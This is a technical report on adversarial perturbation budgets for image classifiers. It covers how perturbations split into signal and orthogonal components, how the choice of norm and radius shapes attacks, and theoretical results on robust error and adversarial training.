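# Signal and noise components of adversarial perturbation budgets

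## What a perturbation budget is and what counts as signal or noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a classifier's input that an attacker chooses to make the classifier err. Typically, the attacker shifts every pixel of a photograph by a tiny amount, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet was a leading image network of the time. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, shifts of 0.25 raised the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%.

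Any study of adversarial attacks has to limit how large a change the attacker may make. This limit, called the perturbation budget or radius, restricts the size of the change but not its direction, which also makes a great difference. Erasing part of the stroke that separates an 8 from a 3 removes information about the digit, while speckling the blank margin by the same total amount does not. Researchers therefore split a perturbation into a signal component, which lies along the directions that determine the class, and an orthogonal component, which is everything else. They know the signal exactly in simple mathematical models but have to estimate it in real images.

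### Budget, robust error and adversarial training

Treat an input as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers (for an image, one per pixel and colour channel) and the attacker's change as a vector $\delta$, so that the classifier receives $x+\delta$. A norm measures the size of $\delta$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Both belong to the family $\|\delta\|_p=(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. A budget $\varepsilon$ allows every change inside the norm ball

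$$B_p(\varepsilon)=\{\delta\in\mathbb{R}^d:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Image researchers often state $\ell_\infty$ budgets in units of 1/255, because an 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start with a general set of allowed perturbations, which for images should capture perceptual similarity. They use the $\ell_\infty$ ball and leave better notions of similarity to future work. The ball only roughly captures perceptual similarity. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers picked out perturbed images more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

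The stated budget can also exceed the change that reaches the classifier. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so attack code clips values outside that range. A pixel at 250/255, for example, can rise by only 5/255 under a budget of 8/255. For this reason, *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives the average size of the perturbation after clipping alongside the nominal budget.

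Robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong prediction. For a classifier $f$,

$$\mathrm{Err}_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\ \delta\in B_p(\varepsilon)\,\big].$$

At $\varepsilon=0$, robust error is the ordinary error rate. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write robust error as ordinary error plus "boundary error", the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to succeed. Nobody can test every point of a ball in thousands of dimensions, so experimenters run an attack algorithm and count its successes, which gives a lower bound on the robust error. The standard algorithm, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps that raise the classifier's loss and moves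 the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

Adversarial training puts the same attack inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, written here for $n$ training examples, a loss $L$ and model parameters $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\delta_i\in B_p(\varepsilon)} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximum looks for the most damaging change to each example, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to withstand it.

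### Data with a known signal

To say which part of $\delta$ attacks the class, one needs a model of where the class sits in the input. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, use the simplest one. They draw a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and set

$$x=y\mu+\xi,$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed vector, the signal, and $\xi$ is a random vector with mean zero, the noise. The data form two clouds, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. In this version the noise points in every direction, including along $\mu$, so a stray point of one class can land among the other. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, rule that out. They place the signal in the first coordinate, at $+r/2$ or $-r/2$, and confine the random part to the other $d-1$ coordinates. The sign of the first coordinate then gives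 the label every time.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the length of the signal with the typical length of the noise:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

The denominator is the typical length of the noise, about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because the squares of $d$ independent coordinates with standard deviation $\sigma$ sum to about $\sigma^2 d$. In one of their synthetic experiments, Clarysse and colleagues use $d=1000$ and $r=12$. The signal then has length 6 and the noise, if $\sigma=1$, has length about 32, so the ratio is roughly 0.19. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate still makes no mistakes. A low SNR makes the signal hard to find from a limited number of examples, but here it doesn't affect how well the signal works once found.

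A second version is motivated by images, with the signal in one region and background in the rest. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, build each input from two patches. One holds $y\mu$ and the other holds Gaussian noise, which they make orthogonal to $\mu$. They prove that the network learns the signal when the sample size $n$ multiplied by a power of the SNR is large enough. When this product is too small, the network can memorise the noise in its training examples and do poorly on new ones. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, allow many patches, exactly one of which carries the signal, and compare that patch to a cat's whisker or a dog's nose.

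*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the patch model to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Each class has its own signal vector, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$. The two vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, so the signal spans a plane instead of a line. The budget $\tau$ applies to each patch separately. With $M$ patches, an attacker can change the image by up to $\tau\sqrt M$ in total $\ell_2$ length, but can change the signal patch by at most $\tau$. Leaving the background patches unchanged does not allow a larger change to the signal patch, as it would under a single budget for the whole image.

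### Splitting a perturbation

Let $u=\mu/\|\mu\|_2$ be the signal direction scaled to length 1. Any perturbation then splits as

$$\delta=\langle\delta,u\rangle\,u+\delta_\perp,$$

where $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of coordinate-by-coordinate products. The first term is the signal component. The remainder $\delta_\perp$ is the orthogonal component, and its inner product with $u$ is zero because $\langle\delta,u\rangle-\langle\delta,u\rangle\|u\|_2^2=0$. By Pythagoras the squared lengths add:

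$$\|\delta\|_2^2=\langle\delta,u\rangle^2+\|\delta_\perp\|_2^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

Take $\mu=(2,2,1)$, which has length 3, so $u=(2/3,\,2/3,\,1/3)$, and let the attacker add $\delta=(-0.2,\,-1.4,\,0.5)$. The inner product is $(-0.4-2.8+0.5)/3=-0.9$.

| | Vector | Squared $\ell_2$ length | Largest coordinate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole perturbation | (−0.2, −1.4, 0.5) | 2.25 | 1.4 |
| Signal component | (−0.6, −0.6, −0.3) | 0.81 | 0.6 |
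| Orthogonal component | (0.4, −0.8, 0.8) | 1.44 | 0.8 |

The perturbation has length 1.5, and 36% of its squared length is in the signal. For an input of class $+1$, it shortens the signal from 3 to 2.1. For an input of class $-1$, the same vector would lengthen the signal to 3.9 and help the classifier, so both the sign and the size of $y\langle\delta,u\rangle$ matter to an attacker.

The last column shows that the division works only for $\ell_2$. The squares of 0.6 and 0.8 add to 1.00, while the square of 1.4 is 1.96. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget one can still split a finished perturbation and compare the $\ell_2$ lengths of the parts, but the budget does not divide into two shares. A component can exceed the $\ell_\infty$ limit even when the whole perturbation does not. For example, with $u=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and a limit of 1, the change $(1,\,1)$ is within the limit, but its signal component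 is $(1.12,\,0.84)$, whose first entry is too large.

In the patch model, $u$ is a vector for the whole input, with $\mu/\|\mu\|_2$ in the signal patch and zeros elsewhere. Pasting a copy of the opposite class's signal into a background patch is therefore a change orthogonal to $u$. The network of Cao and colleagues applies the same filters to every patch and sums the results, so it responds to the copy as it would to the same signal in the signal patch. Li and Li exclude this case because their attacker may only add multiples of the signal vector to the signal patch.

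Some theorists also use "signal component" for the projection of a model's learned weights onto the signal direction, which measures how much of the signal the model has learned. In this report, the term always refers to a component of the perturbation.

### Consistent perturbations

The formulas for robust error and adversarial training both keep the label $y$ fixed while the input changes, which makes sense only if the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. Such a perturbation is called consistent. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, enforce consistency in a linear model by allowing only perturbations orthogonal to the vector that determines the true label.

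Orthogonality is sufficient for consistency in that setting, but not necessary. The attacker in Clarysse and colleagues moves inputs only along the signal, and as long as the budget stays below $r/2$, the first coordinate keeps its sign and the class stays the same. They call an attack "directed" when it uses its budget efficiently to reduce class information, and their examples include small masks over an image and motion blur on a bird. If the noise has a component along $\mu$, as in the model of Chen and colleagues, some inputs start closer to the midpoint than others, so the distance at which the more probable class changes varies by input.

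Other papers make the same distinction in different terms. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) counts imperceptible $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations as consistent, and contrasts them with a "strong adversary" whose perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes irrelevant perturbations, which a model should resist, from relevant ones, which change the true class and should therefore change the model's answer.

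### Three meanings of "noise"

In the data models, noise is the random part $\xi$ of the input, which varies from example to example and carries no information about the class. Noise can also mean wrong labels. Chen and colleagues include both kinds in one model. Besides $\xi$, they allow at most a fraction $\eta$ of the labels to be wrong, without changing the inputs. Clarysse and colleagues use the second meaning when they call their distribution "noiseless", because the input always determines the label even though all but one of its coordinates are random.

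In a third usage, "noise" means the perturbation itself. *Privacy Protection in Personalized Diffusion Models via Targeted Cross-Attention Adversarial Attack* (2024) defines a "noise budget" as the largest change allowed to an input. Its symbol is $\eta$, which Chen and colleagues use for the rate of wrong labels and Goodfellow and colleagues use for the perturbation vector.

The last usage is the most misleading, since an adversarial perturbation may look like static but is far from random. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested the difference on MNIST, a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9% for a network of the same kind. Training with random changes of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on how they drew the changes. Random noise with mean zero has an expected inner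 product of zero with any fixed direction, so it seldom pushes the input far in the damaging direction.

The orthogonal component is also called the noise component because, in the patch models, $\xi$ lies entirely in directions orthogonal to $\mu$. The attacker still chooses this component deliberately.

### The signal in real images

For real data such as photographs, $\mu$ is unknown and has to be estimated, most directly from class means. In the model $x=y\mu+\xi$, multiplying each input by its label and averaging over $n$ examples gives $\mu$ plus an error of length about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. In the experiment by Clarysse and colleagues with $d=1000$, a signal of length 6 and $n=50$, this error has length about 4.5 if $\sigma=1$. The estimated direction is then about 37 degrees off, and a perturbation along it has only about 64% of its squared length in the true signal direction.

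More data shrinks that error, but not the error that arises when the signal's position varies between images. If $\mu$ appears in either of two patches equally often, the average contains half of $\mu$ in each patch and lies 45 degrees from the signal in any single image, and the position of an animal varies much more than this across photographs.

Another estimate uses the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set on or near which natural inputs lie. A researcher can fit a generative model to the images and treat changes that stay on this set as meaningful. However, the manifold includes many directions unrelated to the class. For example, an image of a cat with its head turned is as natural as the original. Clarysse and colleagues list attacks that use nearby samples on the manifold among those that do not visibly reduce class information.

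Human judgement is the remaining option, and for most image tasks people are the oracle, the source of the true labels. But people judge finished images, so a researcher would have to infer a direction from many of their judgements.

There is no reason to expect these estimates to agree, and there is some evidence that statistical and human ones do not. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified only 1.6% of clean digits, so its weights reflected something that separates the classes. Yet the most damaging perturbation, which follows the signs of those weights, has no connection to 3s or 7s that a person can recognise. At 0.25 per pixel, it raised the error to 99%. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, build such a mismatch into their data model, where most patches carry a weak class-specific pattern that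 looks like random texture to people. These non-robust features would count as signal in a statistical estimate but as noise to a human observer.

The mismatch matters in practice because a defence can make a network insensitive to changes that alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack on MNIST networks defended against norm-bounded changes. The attack changed what the image showed without changing the network's answer, and it could reduce accuracy on the new true labels to the level of random guessing.

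## How an attack divides one budget between signal and noise

An attacker with a single $\ell_2$ budget chooses how much of the perturbation to put along the signal. For a linear classifier, the best split depends only on the angle between the classifier's weights and the signal, and can be calculated exactly.

### The worst attack on a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight and predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. Its margin, $y\langle w,x\rangle$, is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation changes the margin by $y\langle w,\delta\rangle$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

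$$y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle\ \ge\ y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_2 .$$

The attacker reaches this bound with $\delta^*=-\varepsilon\,y\,w/\|w\|_2$, which points straight against the weights. Every input of a class gets the same perturbation. The input's own position only decides whether the attack is large enough to succeed. Splitting $\delta^*$ along the signal direction $u$ gives the signal's share of the squared budget:

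$$\frac{\langle\delta^*,u\rangle^2}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\langle w,u\rangle^2}{\|w\|_2^2}=\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\mu$. The size of the budget cancels out.

Suppose there are two dimensions, the signal lies along the first axis, $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the budget is 1. The worst attack on an input of class $+1$ is $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$, which puts 36% of its squared length in the signal and lowers the margin by $0.36+0.64=1$. An attack restricted to the signal direction can lower the margin by at most 0.6, with $(-1,\,0)$, and one restricted to the orthogonal direction can lower it by at most 0.8, with $(0,\,-1)$.

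Near the optimum, the damage depends only weakly on how the budget is divided. An attacker who splits the squared budget equally, with $(-0.71,\,-0.71)$, still lowers the margin by 0.99. An attack algorithm that stops slightly short of the worst perturbation can therefore give a misleading share, in this case 50% instead of 36%.

For a neural network, the same calculation holds approximately when the budget is small enough for the margin to be close to linear. The gradient of the margin with respect to the input then replaces $w$, and the share varies from one input to the next.

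### Separate budgets for the two components

Suppose instead that the attacker has a budget $\varepsilon_s$ for the signal component and another, $\varepsilon_n$, for the orthogonal component. Write the weights as $w=w_s u+w_\perp$, where $w_s=\langle w,u\rangle$. The attacker can now choose each component without giving up any of the other, and the smallest margin within the two budgets is

$$y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon_s|w_s|-\varepsilon_n\|w_\perp\|_2 .$$

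The first term is the margin on the unperturbed input. The second is the loss from moving along the signal, which grows as the classifier relies more on the signal. The third is the loss from moving in all other directions, which is zero if the classifier gives those directions no weight. The classifier withstands every allowed attack on $x$ when the total is positive.

Substituting $x=y\mu+\xi$ makes the difference between the two losses clearer. If $w_s$ is positive, the smallest margin equals

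$$w_s\big(\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon_s\big)+y\langle w,\xi\rangle-\varepsilon_n\|w_\perp\|_2 .$$

Attacking the signal has the same effect as shortening it, and this affects every linear classifier that uses the signal. The orthogonal loss comes entirely from $w_\perp$, so a classifier with $w_\perp = 0$ would avoid it.

With $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ again, the input $(3,\,-0.5)$ of class $+1$ has a margin of $1.8-0.4=1.4$. A single budget of 1 reduces it to 0.4, while separate budgets of 1 and 1 reduce it to zero. The separate budgets allow a total change of length $\sqrt2$, so comparisons between the two settings must account for the extra length. Setting $\varepsilon_s=\varepsilon|\cos\theta|$ and $\varepsilon_n=\varepsilon\sin\theta$ reproduces the loss under a single budget $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon_n=0$ gives the signal-only attacker, and training against it penalises only $|w_s|$.

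### Random directions and $\ell_\infty$ attacks

A signal share is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the share expected from a random perturbation. If a perturbation has fixed length and a uniformly random direction, the $d$ coordinates' shares of its squared length add up to 1 and have equal expectations, so the expected share along any one direction is $1/d$. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has $32\times32\times3=3072$ values per image, so a random perturbation puts on average about 0.03% of its squared length along a given signal direction. An attack with a 10% share has about 300 times the share expected by chance, even though 90% of its squared length lies outside the signal direction.

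Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker moves every coordinate with a non-zero weight by the full $\varepsilon$, against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If all the weights are non-zero, the perturbation has $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ and the signal's share is $\langle\operatorname{sign}(w),u\rangle^2/d$. The share is 100% when the signal is spread evenly over all coordinates and the weights match its signs. It falls to $1/d$ when the signal lies in a single coordinate, even if the other weights are tiny, because the budget limits each coordinate separately and moving each one lowers the margin further. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can therefore look like noise even when the classifier relies almost entirely on the signal.

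The largest change an $\ell_\infty$ attack can make along $u$ is $\varepsilon\|u\|_1$, which ranges from $\varepsilon$ for a signal in one coordinate to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for an evenly spread one. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) extends this quantity to subspaces with many dimensions. The paper expresses each colour channel of CIFAR-10 as 1,024 cosine-wave coefficients and 200 dimensions are enough for a subspace that holds more than 99% of the channel's content. An attack that may change each coefficient by $\varepsilon$ can move the projection onto this subspace by at most $19\varepsilon$ to $21\varepsilon$, depending on the channel, compared with $32\varepsilon$ in the full space. An attack that changes every coefficient by the full $\varepsilon$ can therefore have at most 35% to 43% of its squared length inside the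 subspace. These figures apply to limits on coefficients, not pixels, and the subspace holds most of what varies between images, whether or not it helps to tell the classes apart.

### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) define a version of the SNR that, unlike the ordinary one, accounts for the attacker. They study two equally common classes with Gaussian noise of covariance $\Sigma$, the matrix that records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The attacker may use any perturbation in a convex set symmetric about zero, which covers $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets as well as the pair of separate budgets above.

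Let $z$ be the allowed change that brings the class means closest together, measured relative to the noise:

$$z=\arg\min_{\|z'\|\le\varepsilon}\ (\mu-z')^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z').$$

The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is the distance between the two means that remains after this change,

$$\mathrm{AdvSNR}=2\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)},$$

and the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve is

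$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{AdvSNR}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

The ratio of Dan and colleagues is on a different scale from the SNR defined earlier, which divides by the length of the whole noise vector. With independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and no attacker, their ratio is $2\|\mu\|_2/\sigma$, or $2\sqrt d$ times the earlier SNR. An SNR of 0.19 in 1,000 dimensions becomes 12 on their scale. Their ratio determines the error of the best classifier, because only the noise along a single direction affects that classifier.

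The formula for the error simplifies a theorem in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019). In the proof, the attacker shifts every input of class $+1$ by $-z$ and every input of class $-1$ by $+z$. The attacked data then form two Gaussians centred at $\mu-z$ and $-(\mu-z)$, and their overlap sets a minimum error for any classifier. A linear classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$ achieves exactly this error, so neither side can improve, and the attacker gains nothing in this model from tailoring the perturbation to each input.

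An example from Dan and colleagues shows how much the shape of the signal matters. Both signals have length 6 and the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate, so the two problems are equally easy without an attacker. The first signal is spread evenly, with $6/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate, and the second lies entirely in the first coordinate. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to $6/\sqrt d$, which is 0.06 in 10,000 dimensions. That is enough to erase the spread-out signal completely, which leaves every classifier with a robust error of at least 50%. The concentrated signal shrinks only from 6 to 5.94, and the lowest possible robust error is between one and two in a billion.

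These results depend on a limit to how far each coordinate can move. In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) let the attacker change a few coordinates by any amount. Changing one coordinate is enough to defeat any linear classifier, however well its weights match the signal.

### When the worst attack lies wholly along the signal

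Now let the noise be isotropic, meaning independent and equally strong in every direction, and use an $\ell_2$ budget smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$. The attacker brings the means together fastest by moving straight along the line between them, so $z=\varepsilon u$. The best classifier's weights are then proportional to $\mu$, and its robust error is

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

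The worst attack on this classifier points against $\mu$ and has no orthogonal component. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) points out that the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest robust error in this case. If one class is more common than the other, the best decision boundary moves as the budget grows. In the formula in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the weights are still parallel to $\mu$, so the worst attack still has no orthogonal component.

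For a linear classifier at an angle $\theta$ to the signal, the robust error is $\bar\Phi((\|\mu\|_2\cos\theta-\varepsilon)/\sigma)$. The table compares the best classifier to the one with $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$, for a signal of length 3 along the first axis, $\sigma=1$ and a budget of $\varepsilon=1$.

| Attacker | Error with weights along the signal | Error with weights (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 3.6% |
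| Signal only | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Orthogonal only | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| Any direction | 2.3% | 21.2% |

The orthogonal-only attacker has no effect on the best classifier, but it damages the tilted one more than the signal-only attacker does. In this setting, if the worst attack has an orthogonal component, the classifier gives weight to directions with no information about the class.

The inference is weaker when the noise is stronger in some directions than others. For an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best robust weights as

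$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\,\|w\|_2=\varepsilon,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ rises with the budget. Suppose $\mu=(2,\,2)$ and the noise variances are 1 and 4. With no attacker, the best weights are proportional to $(2,\,0.5)$, because the second coordinate is noisier. An attack on this classifier would put 26% of its squared length outside the signal. At a budget of about 1.5, $\tau$ is 2 and the best weights are proportional to $(2,\,1)$, which leaves 10% outside. Larger budgets turn the weights further towards $\mu$. A moderate orthogonal component is therefore compatible with the best possible classifier, and whether it reveals a flaw depends on the covariance of the noise.

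Ordinary training does not make this adjustment. Kumano studied simplified transformers that learn each new task from labelled examples in their input. When the signal spans directions with different noise levels, ordinary training leaves a gap to the best robust error, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training closes this gap if the network has enough layers. Ordinary training leaves no such gap when the noise is isotropic.

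An $\ell_\infty$ budget can change the direction of the best weights even when the noise is isotropic. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear classifier then uses a soft-thresholded version of $\mu$, which moves each coordinate towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and sets those no larger than $\varepsilon$ in size to zero. Suppose $\mu$ has one coordinate of 3 and 900 coordinates of 0.1, with $\sigma=1$ and a budget of 0.1. The best robust classifier uses only the large coordinate, although the 900 small ones are real signal and account for half of the squared length of $\mu$. Its robust error is about 0.19%, compared with 2.0% for weights along $\mu$. Without an attacker, weights along $\mu$ are far better, with an error of about 0.001% compared with 0.13%. Bhagoji and colleagues trace non-robust features in this model to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the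 norm that describes the noise.

### How overfitting adds weight in noise directions

In practice, the classifier learns its weights from a finite sample, so they contain some of the sample's noise. In the previous section, the label-weighted average of 50 examples lay about 37 degrees from a signal of length 6. If the classifier uses that average as its weights, the worst attack puts 36% of its squared length in noise directions. The tilt hardly matters on clean data, where the error stays below one in a million. But at a budget of 3, the robust error is about 3.5%, compared with 0.13% for weights along $\mu$.

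Overfitting can make this much worse. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well on new data. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that such a model can be extremely vulnerable even when the target function is robust. They study linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, and use the smallest weights that fit every training example. They define adversarial risk as the average squared error under the worst perturbation within a fixed $\ell_2$ budget. As the sample grows, the ordinary excess risk goes to zero, but the adversarial risk goes to infinity.

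The argument depends on many directions in which the inputs vary only slightly. Let $T$ be the total variance in these directions. Each training input has a component $t_i$ in them with squared length of about $T$, and in high dimensions these components are nearly orthogonal. If a training label is wrong by $e_i$, the model can fit it by adding $(e_i/T)\,t_i$ to its weights. This changes the prediction for example $i$ by $e_i$ and barely affects the others. Across $n$ examples with label errors of variance $s^2$, the additions have a total squared length of about $ns^2/T$. Hao and Zhang prove a lower bound of the same form for the squared length of the weights.

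A new natural input is nearly orthogonal to all these additions, so its prediction hardly changes. If the minor variance is spread evenly over $R$ directions, the added squared error is about $ns^2/R$. With $n=100$, $R=10{,}000$, $T=1$ and $s=1$, the typical prediction error from the additions is 0.1, but the added weights have length 10. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 in the direction of the added weights therefore changes the prediction by 1, as much as a typical label error.

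The divergence requires label noise. Without it, the fitted weights are the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, and a projection cannot be longer than the original vector. The fitted weights can still be poorly aligned with the true weights. With isotropic inputs and fewer examples than dimensions, the squared cosine between the two is about $n/d$, so with 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions, about half of the worst attack's squared length is off the true direction. This is consistent with Donhauser and colleagues' finding that exact fitting can hurt robustness even without noise, an effect that Hao and Zhang call mild by comparison.

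Penalising large weights, as ridge regression does, shortens the additions but also shrinks the useful weights. Under further conditions, Hao and Zhang prove that no strength of penalty keeps the adversarial risk bounded while preserving the rate at which the ordinary risk falls. These conditions are restrictive because they require both the input variances and the true weights to decline slowly from one direction to the next. If either declines quickly, a model that keeps only the leading directions can be both accurate and robust. Hao and Zhang also extend the divergence result to wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training.

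Benign overfitting does not always lead to this outcome. According to Zhang and colleagues' work on vision transformers, Chen and colleagues proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit and still come close to the best ordinary and adversarial risk if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own result because the earlier proof assumes little label noise. The training also differs, as Hao and Zhang's theorem uses weights from an ordinary fit with no attacks.

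Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove limits for every method that fits noisy labels exactly or nearly exactly, without assuming a linear model. An attacker can move a test input onto a nearby training point, where the fitted function reproduces that point's label error. If several training points are in reach, the attacker picks the one with the largest error. More data can therefore increase the adversarial risk at a fixed radius, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In one simulation with 80 training points on a line, they compared a smooth fit with a method that passes through every point. Without attacks, the median loss was 0.072 for the smooth fit and 0.093 for the other method. When the attacker could move each input by 0.05 on an interval of length 4, the losses rose to 0.158 and 0.827.

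For images, this mechanism probably matters less than the accumulation of weight in noise directions. The harm depends on $nr^d$, which is roughly the number of training points within radius $r$ when $n$ points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube. With 50,000 images, 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 8/255, that number is effectively zero. Natural images are not spread evenly, but other training images would be within an attacker's reach only if the images lay very close to a set with only a few dimensions.

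## How the norm and the radius of the budget are set

A budget consists of a norm and a radius, and the same radius allows very different attacks under different norms. Researchers have mostly taken both from earlier papers. When they do give a reason for a radius, they usually appeal to what people can see, the distance between the classes or the strength of the signal, and these criteria can lead to very different radii.

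### Comparing the four common norms

Besides $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, researchers use $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ budgets. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can concentrate an $\ell_1$ budget on a few pixels or spread it over many. The $\ell_0$ "norm" counts the coordinates that change, so an $\ell_0$ budget doesn't limit how far each one moves. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same.

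For any vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and any $p\ge 2$,

$$\|x\|_p\ \le\ \|x\|_2\ \le\ d^{\,1/2-1/p}\,\|x\|_p .$$

The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation with $d$ coordinates is at least its $\ell_\infty$ norm and at most $\sqrt d$ times its $\ell_\infty$ norm. The two norms are equal when only one coordinate is non-zero, and their ratio reaches $\sqrt d$ when all coordinates have the same magnitude. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55.4, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to about 1.74. The customary $\ell_2$ budget for the same images is 0.5, less than a third of that.

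The $\ell_2$ budget is still looser in one respect, because it lets an attacker change a single value by the full 0.5, which is 16 times what the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows. Neither budget contains the other, so a defence that withstands one may fail against the other. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball to fit inside the $\ell_2$ ball, its radius would have to shrink to about 2.3/255.

The table shows the most an attacker can change a CIFAR-10 image under four budgets. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ budgets are only examples, and their limits assume that a value can cross the full range from 0 to 1.

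| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest $\ell_2$ length | Largest $\ell_1$ total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ of 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| $\ell_2$ of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28 |
| $\ell_1$ of 12 | 1 | 3.5 | 12 |
| $\ell_0$ of 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |

Zhang and colleagues use the same conversion to extend their theorems on vision transformers from $\ell_2$ to other norms, but print it in reverse as $\|x\|_2\le\|x\|_p\le d^{1/2-1/p}\|x\|_2$. The vector $(1,\,1)$ is a counterexample, since its $\ell_2$ length is 1.41 and its $\ell_\infty$ length is 1. A more general inequality in their appendix is also wrong, although the special cases for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ that follow it are correct. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that an $\ell_p$ budget of $\tau$ can reach an $\ell_2$ length of up to $d^{1/2-1/p}\tau$. A theorem that holds up to some $\ell_2$ radius therefore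 covers only a smaller $\ell_\infty$ radius, which is 32 times smaller when $d=1024$, as in their synthetic data.

The conversion also helps interpret experiments that combine several norms. In one test, Zhang and colleagues set the $\ell_\infty$ radius to one thirtieth of the $\ell_2$ radius. An MNIST image has 784 values, so a change within the $\ell_\infty$ limit had an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\sqrt{784}/30 \approx 0.93$ times the $\ell_2$ radius, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack could add nothing on those images. Their $\ell_1$ radius was 20 times the $\ell_2$ radius, which did allow new attacks.

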